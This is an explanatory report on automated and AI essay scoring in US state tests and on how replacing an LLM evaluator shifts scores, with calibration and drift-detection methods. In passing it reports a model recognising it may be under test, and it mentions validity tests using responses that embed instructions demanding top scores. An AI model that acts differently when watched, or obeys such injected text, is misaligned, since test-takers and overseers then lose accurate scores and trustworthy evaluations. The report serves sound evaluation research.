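Subgroup results also depend on the limit. On one grade 3 reading question, the engine scored all seven student groups higher than human raters did, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. The question passed for every group under the limit of 0.15 but would have failed for every group under the tighter limit of 0.10.

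The agreement figures also leave out essays that automatically got a zero. For example, the engine gave a zero without human review to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that mostly copied the passage. About 10% of all essays, and 16% of those in grade 3, got a zero this way. The published kappas therefore don't show whether these rules are right.

### The dispute over rescored tests

Parents and school districts in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a test, and they pay $50 if the score stays the same. In 2025, 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted came back with higher scores, compared with 43% of more than 4,600 answers the year before. At one high school, the changes moved seven students from failing the English test to passing it. Statewide, rescoring changed the scores on about 28% of 21,600 tests.

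These figures, which critics took as evidence that the engine was too strict, would include many increases even if it were not, because a review can raise a score but never lower it. In the 2024 study, engine and human scores for an essay's ideas, out of 6, differed on 41% to 51% of essays. If half of such differences favour the student, rescoring randomly chosen essays would raise the scores of a fifth to a quarter of them. Districts also choose tests that look underscored, as a state official pointed out. Humans had originally scored some of the rescored tests.

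That explanation works less well for third grade. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and scores rose on 85% of them, with nearly 40% of those rising by at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Such large gains suggest a problem with how a particular kind of answer was scored, possibly the answers that automatically received zeros. Having people rescore a random sample of third-grade essays, including those with zeros, and report both increases and decreases would show how common the problem was.

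A group of districts sued over the engine in 2024. In July 2025 a court ruled against them, citing expert evidence for the validity of automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a person and the engine agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is correct for a single essay, but a consistent difference over many essays shows that one is stricter than the other.

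### Massachusetts and New Jersey

In Massachusetts, a teacher found scoring errors caused by a technical fault. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, an article on Boston.com, reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays got wrong scores in 2025, across 145 districts. In July, a teacher in Lowell compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores. Two scores were off, by one and two points, and a third essay had received 0 out of 7, which a district official later changed to 6. The testing company, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was resolved by early August.

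If the faulty essays were spread evenly, the 10% human check in grades 3 to 8 should have included about 140 of them. They made up fewer than 1 essay in 500, so if each faulty essay had lost 3 points, the average would have fallen by less than 0.01 points. Agreement statistics for a whole question cannot detect a fault this rare. To find it, someone would have to look at each large gap between an engine score and a human score. Grade 10 has a stronger safeguard, because Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* specifies one human and one engine score for every essay.

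New Jersey used to do the same. A former state director of assessments told Government Technology that, from about 2016, the state paired one human score with one engine score and called in a second person when the two differed widely. In 2026 the state moved to AI scoring and introduced new adaptive tests, which choose questions to suit each student. According to NJ21st's *New Test, New Rules* (2026), the English test now has one long writing task instead of two, and the mathematics test has no tasks that need a human reader.

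The tests also have a new reporting scale, so the old pass marks no longer apply (New Jersey Department of Education, *2026 NJSLA A and NJGPA A Standard Setting presentation*, 2026). The state board adopted new pass marks in August and September, according to the department's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) reports that the changes make trends hard to determine. As with NAEP in 1986, too much changed at once to tell how much of any difference came from the scoring. The state could isolate the effect of the scoring by also scoring a sample of the 2026 essays by the old method.

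### Rechecking an engine after an update

Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* explains that an engine's accuracy drops when the distribution of students' scores changes, so a programme has to recheck even an unaltered engine. The article also cites simulations in which updating the engine may make scores from different years less comparable over time.

The acceptance rules are too weak for an update because they compare each version with human raters and never with the previous version. An old engine could average 0.14 standard deviations below the human raters and its replacement 0.14 above. Both would pass, but the change would raise the average score by 0.28 standard deviations. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, students would gain 0.84 points on average without writing any better.

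A programme can measure how an engine update affects scores by having both versions score a fixed set of earlier papers. The set should contain each score in its usual proportion, for the reasons Donoghue and Sgammato give about trend rescoring. The programme should then repeat the comparison for each question and student group, because an update with no overall effect can raise one group's scores and lower another's.

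It also has to work out the effect on reported scores. Equating can correct for a new version that scores everyone higher by the same amount, but not for one that favours some students over others of equal ability.

### Engines copy their raters' drift

An engine trained on human scores also reproduces any shift in scoring the raters share. Texas retrains its models each spring so that they reflect how students are writing and how people are scoring that year. If all the raters became half a point stricter, the retrained engine would too, and its agreement with them would stay just as high.

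Texas usually publishes its questions after use, so it cannot repeat them the following year. But raters scored answers to the same questions in the trials, and this year's raters could rescore some of those answers. The state could also compare the engine's two versions, one trained on trial scores and the other on live scores, because both scored the same live answers. A gap between their averages could mean that the raters had changed, or that students wrote differently in the trial.

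ETS has tested the reverse, using the engine to monitor human raters. In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) compared e-rater with human raters on the GRE's writing section. They found acceptable agreement, similar to that in earlier research, and concluded that tracking the gap between human and engine scores over time helps keep the scale's meaning consistent.

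The method costs little and can detect small changes. If human scores average 3.8 in one year and 3.6 two years later, while a frozen engine's scores average 3.8 both times, the human average has fallen by 0.2 relative to the engine's. With 10,000 essays a year and a typical gap of 0.7 points between the human and engine scores on an essay, the standard error of that change is 0.01.

The change could still have happened because raters became stricter, or because students got worse at something the engine measures poorly, such as reasoning. Trend rescoring can separate these two causes. The engine must also not change at all throughout, because a new version would move the reference point. ETS owns e-rater, so the company has a commercial interest in finding a use for the engine.

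### What generative models have to prove

Engines like e-rater combine chosen features of an essay to predict a human score. A generative language model can instead score an essay from a rubric and written instructions, without any training on human scores for that test. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, argue that such a model needs more evidence than an older engine because nobody can trace how it reaches a score. Besides the usual comparisons with people, they ask for:

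- a record of why the programme chose the model, the exact wording of its instructions, and any examples or further training
- repeated scoring of the same responses, to measure how much the scores vary
- experts' review of the reasons the model gives for its scores
- tests with responses that contain instructions to the model, such as a demand for the highest score
- wider fairness checks, including what the developer has disclosed about the training data.

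Their trial of GPT-4 on essays from three ETS tests illustrates the gaps. GPT-4 had no example essays to work from, and its kappa with human raters was lower than e-rater's every time:

| Test | GPT-4 and human | e-rater and human |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis (for teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically scored weak essays one point too high and the best essays one point too low. Experts judged its stated reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. The samples were too small to compare student groups, and Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using GPT-4's scores alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can infer little about current models from its kappas, but a newer model would still need the same kinds of evidence.

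An older engine always gives the same essay the same score, but GPT-4 did not, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A further-trained version of Llama, which users can run on their own computers, was perfectly consistent. Companies also withdraw old versions of the models they offer online, so a programme may be unable to keep the model it validated. Casabianca and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the same set of responses in every scoring period, as in trend rescoring, and replacing the set when the student population changes.

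## What happens to scores when an AI evaluator is replaced

A programme that scores with an online language model may have to replace it at short notice. Several experiments in 2026 measured how this affects scores by having the old and new evaluators score the same responses, much as trend rescoring does with human raters.

### Twelve models and the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models from four providers score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. American pupils wrote the other 1,400. Model fees were about $460.

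The most generous model, Meta's Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores on the Brazilian essays. The harshest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points between the two models. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

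Trained human raters differ far less than the models do. On the American essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

Five of the comparisons were between an older and a newer model from the same company. The table shows the change in average score on the Brazilian essays and each model's quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores.

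| Replacement | Change in average score | Kappa, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would have fallen by 0.74 standard deviations although no student wrote any worse. A standard deviation is about 180 points, so the limit of 0.15 standard deviations that testing programmes use for scoring engines is about 27 points. Only Nova 2 Lite, at 23 points below the human average, would have met it.

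Sunkavalli had predicted that a new version would change severity while kappa stayed about the same. This held for only one of the five replacements, Llama. In the other four, kappa changed too. Llama's average score went from about 30 points above the human average to about 40 points below it. Kappa stayed about the same because Llama's scores were about as far from the human ones as before, but in the other direction. A programme that monitored only kappa would have missed this 71-point fall.

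Rescoring a small fixed set of essays can detect these shifts. With 20 essays scored by both versions, a paired *t*-test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. The change on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which is too large to reveal a 19-point shift.

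Sunkavalli worked alone and reached all the models through one online platform, so the shifts may include changes in the platform's software as well as in the models. During the study, the provider stopped serving Sonnet 4 to accounts like Sunkavalli's, so that model never scored the American essays. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from essay-correction websites that do not identify the raters. This makes the gap between any model and the human standard uncertain, but not the gap between two models.

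### How much calibration repairs

Calibration here means having people score a sample of essays and using the sample to convert a model's scores to the human scale. Before calibration, the models' typical error on the Brazilian essays was 191 points. Sunkavalli tried several conversions on essays that had played no part in fitting them:

| Conversion | Human-scored essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
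| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Add the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Add the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Equipercentile equating did worst because 100 essays are too few to estimate a separate adjustment for each part of the scale. The other methods soon stopped improving, for a reason that a little arithmetic makes clear:

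typical error² = (average difference)² + (disagreement about individual essays)²

Removing Sonnet 4.6's average difference of 189 points would cut its error from 243 points to 153 (243² is roughly 189² + 153²). Removing Llama 3.3's average difference of 30 points would cut its error only from 183 points to 181 (183² is roughly 30² + 181²). The remaining error is disagreement about which essays are better, and part of that is error in the human scores.

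Calibration therefore corrects averages much better than individual results. When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays, the false drop of 133 points shrank to 0.1 points on average, and any one calibration would usually be within 13 points of the right answer. But with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of essays before calibration. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

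Averaging several scores from the same model for each essay does not help much either. Most of the models were already consistent, and averaging makes scores more precise but does not correct a model that scores 189 points too low.

### Three ways in which a new evaluator can differ

A harsher evaluator and one that prefers different work need different remedies. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate the possibilities with a formula for the score that an evaluator gives to a piece of work *x*:

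*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

- *z*(*x*) is the quality of the work on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty.
- *w* is the weight the evaluator gives to each criterion. The dot means multiplying each quality by its weight and adding up the results.
- *b* is a constant added to every piece of work.
- *g* turns the total into a reported score, with higher totals getting higher scores.

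If only *b* changes, the origin of the scale has moved. The new evaluator scores all the work higher or lower by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

If *w* changes, the order changes too. Suppose the old evaluator gives soundness a weight of 0.6 and novelty 0.4, and the new one does the reverse:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
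| B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

A scored higher than B under the old evaluator but scores lower under the new one. No conversion table can fix this, because A and C both scored 6.4 under the old evaluator and a table can give only one new score for 6.4.

If *g* becomes nearly flat, the evaluator gives the same score to work of very different quality, and converting the scores cannot recover the difference.

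Zhang and Yang looked for these failures in three families of downloadable models, so they could be sure that each version stayed the same throughout. The models scored research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences from 2022 to 2026. In the table, agreement in order is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the proposals identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

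| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.45 more lenient |
| Agreement in order, old and new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Agreement when one version scores twice | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.34 to 0.76 |
| Pairs of proposals tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |
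| Main failure | Origin | Order | Resolution |

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, relevant comment on each, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in its scores. The same model used the scale normally on computer programs, some of which had deliberate bugs. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, instructions and task, and a test on programs would not have revealed it.

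The average shift in scores between the two Gemma versions was misleadingly small, at 0.11 standard deviations, because larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. An evaluator can improve and still give scores that aren't comparable with earlier ones. The new version may rank proposals better than the old one, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' scores for soundness, the highest of the six models.

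A change of version also affects which proposals are selected, and between 37% and 59% of those in the top 30% were different under the new version. Part of this turnover is chance, because the selection also changes when the same version scores twice. In a second analysis that allowed for this, turnover was 34% to 52%, of which the new version accounted for 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The Mistral figures mean little because nearly all its scores are tied, so the tie-breaking rule decides which proposals are in the top 30%.

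Newer models know more, which could explain the gaps. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap hardly changed, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much as relevant ones. However, they deliberately left the proposals' defects off the lists, so the test does not show how expert criticism would have affected the gap.

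### Why one conversion repairs the average but not the order

Zhang and Yang also tried to predict new scores from old ones with a straight line, as in linear equating. They fitted the line on 24 proposals and required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on the others. The line failed this test for both model families they tried. The old version of Gemma had scored all 24 proposals between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate the slope reliably. The estimated slope was 2.5, and the correction made the gap much larger.

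A more representative sample helped reduce the average gap. A line fitted to 80 proposals drawn at random typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap, though only 25% of Gemma's. But even a line fitted to all 220 proposals in the pool barely reduced the gaps on individual proposals. The standard deviation of those gaps fell from 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

This is the problem of proposals A and C on a larger scale. Converting scores with a rising line cannot change the order of the proposals. That may not matter to a programme that reports only averages, but one that chooses the best proposals needs the new evaluator to score the old ones again.

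### An audit before the new evaluator takes over

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 model calls to find out which remedy a replacement needs. Both versions score a frozen reference set, a fixed set of responses with fixed human scores. Theirs has 48 proposals, including 12 that are known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The checks come in this order:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Action |
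|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new evaluator |
| Order | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself | Rescore everything, or keep the old evaluator |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass or fail decisions | Calibrate |

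The resolution check comes before calibration because calibrating an evaluator that gives everything the same score would achieve nothing. The check needs to look at both the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals and whether the scores are all identical. In random resamples of the 48 proposals, the gap flagged the collapsed Mistral model only 51% of the time, whereas its identical scores were obvious.

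The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tried them on two pairs of models available only online. On the reference set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the audit recommended calibration. When both models scored 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 instead of 0.45, and they disagreed on 33% of pass or fail decisions instead of 12.5%. The audit had badly underestimated the shift, but calibration still cut the disagreement to 19%. In the other pair, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the more capable model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the faster one. The audit again recommended calibration, but nobody checked it on a larger set.

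The order check is the weak part of the scheme. On the reference set, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed in order at 0.85, while each agreed with itself at about 0.9. Applied literally, the check would therefore have required a full rescoring. The same is true for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, so no pair with repeated scores would have reached calibration. The thresholds the researchers tested on the online models covered only resolution and origin, so a programme that adopts the audit would have to set its own tolerance for disagreement in order.

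The evidence is also limited to three families and two online pairs, and nearly all of it concerns research proposals. Qwen's average score on the computer programs did not change detectably, so an audit has to use the kind of work the evaluator will score.

### Whether newer evaluators are stricter or better

Zhang and Yang tested a common belief that newer evaluators are harsher. They and Sunkavalli both found shifts in both directions. Results from the newest models give the belief more support. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models released between February and November 2026 review papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human reviewers had not yet reached their decisions, so the models could not have learned the outcomes.

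Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers on the accepting side of the scale, and Opus 5.5 rated 10% of them there. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. About 24% of the conference's human ratings were on the accepting side, so the older models were too generous and the newer ones too strict. OpenAI's models were strict in every version, with between 0% and 29% of their ratings on the accepting side.

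Even when Guo told the models to accept about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

To find where the harshness came from, Guo removed the ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the share of accepting ratings by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After another model rewrote the reviews in neutral language, they typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. A model that checked a sample of the weaknesses against the papers found support for more than 80% of those from each version. Much of the extra strictness therefore seems to come from finding more faults, most of them real.

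The two Opus versions agreed more on how papers ranked than on the ratings themselves. On 57 papers, their estimates of each paper's rank among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. When Guo accepted the top 30% by each version's own ranking, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers. With the raw ratings, they agreed on 32, which is no better than chance. A separate cut-off for each version thus made the versions more consistent with each other, but not detectably closer to the human reviewers.

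A newer evaluator is not reliably more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight models on four sets of judgements with human answers. In two model families, they compared each model with the next one up. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, a step that raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set. None of the steps between successive releases from the company MiniMax made a significant difference.

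Two versions of an evaluator can be equally accurate and still make different judgements, because the newer one may correct as many errors as it introduces. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Even where the newer version was better on average, it misjudged some documents that its predecessor had judged correctly.

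Differences between evaluators can change which system wins a comparison. Han (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 contests between nine AI systems, using contests that people had already voted on. Agreement between each model's ranking of the systems and the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The models came from different providers, so the result is evidence about switching providers rather than moving to a new version of the same model.

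### Studies with more favourable results

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about calibration in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They provide 32 recorded conversations with human scores of how successful each one was. Users have a new evaluator score the same 32 conversations, then convert all its scores to the human scale by linear equating.

The researchers also tested the conversion on phone calls about booking or changing flights, which they had not used to fit it. The average distance between different evaluators' distributions of overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29.

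Matching distributions doesn't make the scores accurate. The conversion keeps each evaluator's ranking of the calls, and the best correlation with the human scores was only 0.32. When asked which of two calls the agent had handled better, no evaluator beat the rule of picking the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time. After calibration, two evaluators could have the same average score and still disagree about almost every call.

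Some studies have found models that score much like people. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) compared ten models with human experts on two kinds of writing task, using the many-facet Rasch model to estimate severity. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally accurate and consistent and had smaller rater effects, though the researchers warn that their sample is too small to rank the models. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on a set of English essays.

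These results fit with Sunkavalli's, in which Nova 2 Lite and Llama 3.3 were also close to the human average while other models were far from it. They show that a programme can find an evaluator with about the right severity for a particular task, but they do not test whether its successor would be equally severe. Llama 4 scored the same essays 71 points lower than Llama 3.3 did.

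## Which testing practices carry over to successive AI evaluators

A developer who replaces an AI evaluator will probably have to do it again. Over several years, each new evaluator is often trained partly on the previous one's output, and the systems being scored change too. Testing programmes have much the same problem because their raters and students change each year. AI evaluators meet some of the assumptions behind these programmes' practices better than human raters do, and others worse.

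| Practice | Main assumption | Do AI evaluators meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity papers | The rater treats them like live work | At first, but not once the papers reach the training data |
| Trend rescoring | The rater is equally strict on old and new responses | Not reliably, though a developer can check |
| Severity models | One number describes a rater's severity | Often not |
| Anchor questions | The questions stay equally difficult | Only while they stay private |
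| Links to several earlier forms | The links have independent errors | Doubtful for versions from one company |
| Bridge studies | Both versions are available at once | Yes, until the provider withdraws the old one |
| Cohort predictions | The population changes slowly | No |
| Comparative judgement | Judges can allow for harder questions | No need, if old and new systems answer the same prompts |
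| Acceptance thresholds | Human scores are the better standard | Usually, but perhaps not for much longer |

### Running two evaluators on the same work

A bridge study normally needs two random groups, because a student who takes both versions of a test may be tired or practised by the second. But two AI evaluators can score the same outputs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 180 points, as on the Brazilian essays, and the gap between two evaluators' scores for one essay has a standard deviation of 100. If each evaluator scored its own random group of 500 essays, the estimated shift would have a standard error of 180 × √(2 ÷ 500) = 11.4 points. If both scored the same 500 essays, the standard error would be 100 ÷ √500 = 4.5 points for the same number of scorings.

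AI scoring is also cheap enough for every evaluator to score every essay. Human raters usually have only a few exam papers in common, so a testing programme needs a Rasch model to estimate how severe each rater is. Sunkavalli had 12 AI evaluators score all the Brazilian essays, and simple averages of their scores ranked the evaluators by severity in the same order as two versions of the Rasch model did.

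The model's assumption that each rater has a single severity is harder to defend. Relative to trained raters, all 11 evaluators were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of American essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Severity also shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations, in different directions for different models, when Sunkavalli changed the instructions to ask for one overall score for each Brazilian essay instead of five part scores. A calibration therefore applies only to one evaluator, one task and one set of instructions, and changing the instructions calls for the same checks as changing the AI model.

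A developer who has kept the old evaluator can also run it on today's outputs, whereas no testing programme can bring back last year's raters unchanged. Running the old evaluator tests the main assumption of trend rescoring, which is that the two evaluators differ by the same amount on both years' outputs. Suppose the new evaluator scores 5 points lower than the old one on last year's outputs but 12 points lower on this year's. A 5-point correction, estimated from last year's outputs alone, would leave this year's scores 7 points too low on the old scale.

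All of this depends on access to the old version, and Sunkavalli lost that access for one model. A developer who relies on an online model should have it score the whole reference set and a varied sample of recent outputs before the provider withdraws it.

### Telling a changed evaluator from a changed system

A provider may also update the model behind an evaluator without announcing it. If a chatbot's average score then falls, the developer has to find out whether the chatbot got worse or the evaluator got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with a design much like trend rescoring:

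1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside 200 responses with fixed human scores. The evaluator scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the evaluator rescores one of these responses, drawn at random, for every five live responses.
3. One statistical test watches the live scores for a fall. Another watches the gap on the reference responses for a change in either direction.
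4. If the reference test raises an alarm first, or within 300 live responses after the live test does, the verdict is that the evaluator changed. If the live test raises an alarm and the reference test stays silent for longer than that, the verdict is that the system changed.

The rule works because changes to the chatbot cannot alter the 200 fixed responses. The human scores are not essential for detecting a change in the evaluator, since they stay the same and cancel out when the gap is compared with the baseline. Li warns that these scores can go out of date as standards change. Outdated scores could make a better evaluator look worse, though they would not make an unchanged one look changed.

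The usual practice is to test the gap on a rolling window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. A stream of 1,200 live responses includes about 240 rescorings, which means about 240 tests at the 5% level. In Li's experiment, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

In Li's own test, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each rescoring, bets that the gap will fall on a particular side of the baseline. If the evaluator has not changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long the monitoring lasts. If it has changed, the money tends to grow. The test uses ten gamblers, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. In the experiment it was 3%.

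To test detection, Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash a quarter of the way through each stream. The replacement raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the test detected the change in 60 runs on each dataset.

| Reference responses | Rescorings | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 per 20 live responses | 7% | 7% |
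| 150 | 1 per 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 per 5 | 100% | 83% |

The rule never attributed this change to the system, but a more lenient evaluator raises scores, so it was unlikely to set off the live test, which looks only for falls. Stricter scoring instructions were a better trial of the rule because they lowered the live scores. The rule then correctly attributed the change to the evaluator in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

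A reference set that is too small can mislead the developer. In a trial with an artificial shift, 50 reference responses and one rescoring per 20 live responses, the live test usually raised an alarm long before the reference test did, and the rule wrongly attributed the shift to the system in 98 of 120 runs. When both the evaluator and the system have changed, the rule flags only the evaluator, so the developer has to recalibrate before finding out whether the system got worse. Because the reference test pools all topics, it could also miss an evaluator that became stricter only on, say, computer code.

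### One fixed reference or a chain

Once a developer knows that the evaluator has changed, the new one needs calibrating, either to the previous evaluator or to a frozen reference set. In Sunkavalli's study, calibration on 100 human-scored essays had a typical error of 6.6 points on the 1,000-point Brazilian scale. Suppose a developer calibrates each evaluator to the one before on a fresh sample of essays, and each link is equally precise. By the formula for a chain of equatings, the typical error after 16 generations is:

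6.6 × √16 = 26.4 points

If the developer instead calibrates every generation to the same human-scored set, the sixteenth is off by only about 6.6 points rather than 26. The difference matters because 26 points is nearly all of the 0.15 standard deviations that testing programmes allow between a scoring engine and human raters.

The figure for the chain assumes that the link errors are independent and average zero. Evaluators from one company probably share training data, so they may share errors. If the errors of any two links had a correlation of 0.2, the accumulated error would double to 6.6 × √(16 + 16 × 15 × 0.2) = 52.8 points. A bias of 2 points per link, always in the same direction, would add 32 points over the 16 links. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation or bias for a long series of evaluators.

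The chain does badly because it uses new essays at every link. If a developer calibrated each evaluator to the previous one on the same 100 essays, error would not accumulate, even if the developer used the human scores only for the first link. Each correction would make the new evaluator's average on those essays equal to the previous evaluator's, and therefore to the original human average.

A chain can be more precise for comparing neighbouring generations. If a developer calibrates two evaluators to the human scale with independent errors, those errors typically put them 6.6 × √2 = 9.3 points apart, compared with 6.6 for a single link. A chain and a fixed reference are equally precise at two links, and the fixed reference is better from the third onwards. Using the same reference essays each time makes the calibration errors partly identical, and the shared part cancels when the evaluators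 are compared.

A developer can also link a new evaluator to several old ones, as testing programmes link a new test form to several old forms. Shared training data would reduce the benefit, because the old evaluators may all have the same fault and averaging them would not remove it.

Fixed references also work for AI benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) borrows the fixed-parameter method, which holds earlier anchor questions at their old values, to add new question sets to a benchmark. With 100 anchor questions per set, the method predicted a model's accuracy on the full set to within 2 to 3 percentage points. The error stayed stable as the number of sets grew, and re-estimating everything each time was no more accurate.

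The method needed answers from about 100 reference models to be reliable on one of the two benchmarks, but 25 were enough on the other. Because Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing question sets in random order, their result shows that the statistical error need not build up, but it does not cover anchor questions that leak into later models' training. The benchmark questions also have definite right answers, so the calculation does not involve an evaluator's severity.

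### What can spoil a reference set

A human rater may recognise a validity paper after seeing it several times. An AI evaluator normally starts each scoring afresh, so it won't recognise a paper just because it has scored it before. But if the paper and its score enter the training data, every later generation may be trained on them. Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by giving models the first 150 words of essays and checking whether they could continue them word for word. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of it, although a model can be familiar with an essay without being able to reproduce it.

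Zhang and Yang found more reason for concern with research proposals drawn from conference submissions. The newer Qwen model could identify 29% of them, compared with 12% for the older one. The difference between the two versions' scores was also about 0.16 standard deviations larger on proposals that a model recognised. But these proposals were older and better than the others, so recognition may not be the cause.

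One precaution is to keep a second reference set sealed until an evaluator changes. If the new evaluator agrees much more closely with the human scores on the routine set than on the sealed one, the routine set has probably leaked.

An evaluator might also recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the responses before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a new model usually considered that it might be in a test. That finding comes from tests of the model's own conduct, and there is little direct evidence on whether evaluators score reference responses differently from live ones. Either way, mixing unmarked reference responses into live work, in the same format, is a sensible safeguard.

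A reference set can also become too easy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a Rasch model to place AI models on a scale, and warns that fixed items locate a model poorly if its ability lies outside the range of the models used to build the scale. Suppose 100 questions are all equally difficult. A model 3 logits above that difficulty gets about 95 right, and a model 4 logits above gets about 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model at the questions' difficulty and one 1 logit above it would differ by about 23 correct answers. The paper's remedy is to generate new items near the stronger model's level and attach them to the existing scale.

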